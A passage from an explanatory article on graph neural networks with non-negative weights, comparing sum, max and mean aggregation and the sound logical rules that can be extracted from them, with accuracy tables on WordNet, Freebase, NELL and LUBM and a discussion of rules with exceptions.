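| WordNet with hierarchy rules | 92.7 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 86.2 |
| WordNet with symmetry rules | 96.1 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 93.1 |
| WordNet with cup rules and exceptions | 78.0 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 62.0 |
| WordNet benchmark | 91.5 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 95.0 |
| Freebase benchmark | 58.8 | 91.0 | 52.9 | 89.9 |
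| NELL benchmark | 58.9 | 70.6 | 65.7 | 83.1 |

On the dataset with exceptions, the restriction lowered performance more for sum than for max with all four scoring functions, by 11 to 20 points compared with 5 to 17. Accumulation may explain this too. All entities started with the same feature, so the values in a sum network grew with the number of edges, and without negative weights nothing could offset that growth. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

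The large gains on Freebase reflect the weakness of the unrestricted models as much as the benefit of the restriction. The unrestricted max model accepted 96.5 percent of the true facts, but only 55 percent of the facts it accepted were true. The researchers suggest that such models may have overfitted.

All of the monotonic models had sound rules, but many of these rules were false. One max network had learned a sensible rule: if one word is derivationally related to another (like "decide" and "decision"), the relation also holds in the other direction. But a max network trained on Freebase had learned that if y is the official language of a country, then y lies in the county y. The number of sound rules is therefore a poor measure of quality. On NELL, max networks with the NAM scoring function had an average of 970 sound rules out of 980 possible rules with one condition. These models accepted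 every true fact in the test, but were only 53 percent accurate because they also accepted most of the false ones.

### Why mean aggregation allows so few rules

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies mean networks with non-negative weights. Some have no equivalent set of rules even in first-order logic, which is strictly more expressive than a single application of Datalog rules. For example, a mean network can check whether at least half of a node's neighbours have some feature, which first-order logic can't express.

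Individual rules can still be sound, but only very simple ones add anything. Suppose the rule about sick contacts is sound for a mean network. As a person with one sick contact gains more contacts about whom the graph contains no other facts, the average in the "sick" channel approaches zero, but the score must never fall below the threshold. Because the score changes continuously with the average, it must also reach the threshold when the average is exactly zero. The network therefore predicts an infection for anyone who has a contact, sick or not.

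Morris and Horrocks prove the same for a broad class of monotonic rules. Any sound rule in the class follows from sound rules that depend only on the node's own features and whether it has at least one neighbour through a given relation, not on the neighbours' features. Testing each of these simpler rules also requires only one graph, with a single neighbour.

This restriction is clear in the data with symmetry rules. The experiments again represented each pair of entities as a node, so R(x, y) and R(y, x) were features of two neighbouring nodes. The monotonic mean network was 100 percent accurate, but it could have no useful sound rule from one to the other. The researchers found an average of 0.4 sound rules per network, none of them a symmetry rule. In the 2024 experiments by Morris and colleagues, all the symmetry rules behind the same kind of WordNet data were sound for sum networks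 with non-negative weights.

To explain the remaining predictions, Morris and Horrocks construct longer rules that also limit the number of neighbours. A rule might require one sick contact and no more than three contacts in total, so that the average can't fall too far. They prove that every prediction of a monotonic mean network has a sound rule of this kind, which describes the node's whole surroundings. On LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average, and one had 1,914. When they looked for a short rule first, on average they found one for all but 22 of 1,990 correct positive predictions.

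Some of the short rules were reasonable, such as "every research assistant is a graduate student". Others revealed problems with training. One network had learned that everything is a publication. Publications in this dataset have no incoming edges, so they receive no messages. With either sum or max aggregation, if a network with non-negative weights predicts "publication" for a node with no features and no messages, it must predict the same for every other node, because extra features or messages can't lower the score.

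Morris and Horrocks also give accuracies for all three aggregators. Each cell shows the accuracy in percent without restrictions and then with non-negative weights.

| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LUBM | 96.1 → 91.0 | 97.1 → 91.5 | 95.7 → 91.6 |
| WordNet with hierarchy rules | 98.9 → 98.8 | 99.5 → 99.8 | 99.3 → 99.9 |
| WordNet with symmetry rules | 99.1 → 100 | 99.4 → 100 | 99.3 → 100 |
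| WordNet with hierarchy rules and exceptions | 89.5 → 66.9 | 86.2 → 71.6 | 86.9 → 69.5 |
| WordNet benchmark | 93.9 → 94.9 | 93.7 → 95.5 | 93.6 → 95.5 |
| Freebase benchmark | 68.4 → 73.8 | 68.7 → 71.8 | 67.0 → 75.8 |
| NELL benchmark | 51.8 → 92.0 | 75.2 → 93.4 | 51.2 → 93.2 |

With non-negative weights, max, sum and mean aggregation score within 1.5 points of each other on five of the seven datasets. Max does best on the Freebase benchmark and mean does best on the data with exceptions, so none is clearly the most accurate overall. Morris and Horrocks suggest using max or sum when the rules must be sound.

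The NELL result is less impressive than it looks. The unrestricted max network accepted only 3.5 percent of the true facts, which suggests a badly chosen threshold. Morris and colleagues (2024) note that the validation data contained few examples useful for choosing a threshold, because most of its entity pairs shared no fact in the input.

### Conclusions that an extra fact cancels

The infection task also has an exception, because immunity cancels the effect of a sick contact. A monotonic network that receives Immune(x) as a feature can't learn this exception, whether it uses sum or max. If it predicts that Ann is infected, adding the fact that she is immune can't change that prediction.

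In this case there is a way around the problem. If the data mark people without immunity as susceptible, the exception becomes an ordinary condition:

Contact(x, y) ∧ Sick(y) ∧ Susceptible(x) → Infected(x)

This requires someone to know who is not immune. In an incomplete knowledge graph, the absence of Immune(Ann) may only mean that nobody recorded it. Exceptions that involve neighbours are harder still, because replacing "none of x's contacts is a doctor" with a feature of x would require checking all the contacts in advance, and the feature could become false whenever x gained a new contact.

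Non-negative weights are therefore a reasonable choice when new facts should add conclusions but never remove them, as with hierarchy or symmetry. When exceptions matter, approximate rules may be more useful. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, work with Simple Graph Convolution, a linear type of graph neural network. For each node, they find a minimal set of features, from that node or others, that is enough to preserve the predicted class. They then train decision trees on these sets and read general rules from the trees. The rules are compact and agree closely with the network on benchmark data, but this is a weaker guarantee than soundness, which would cover every graph.
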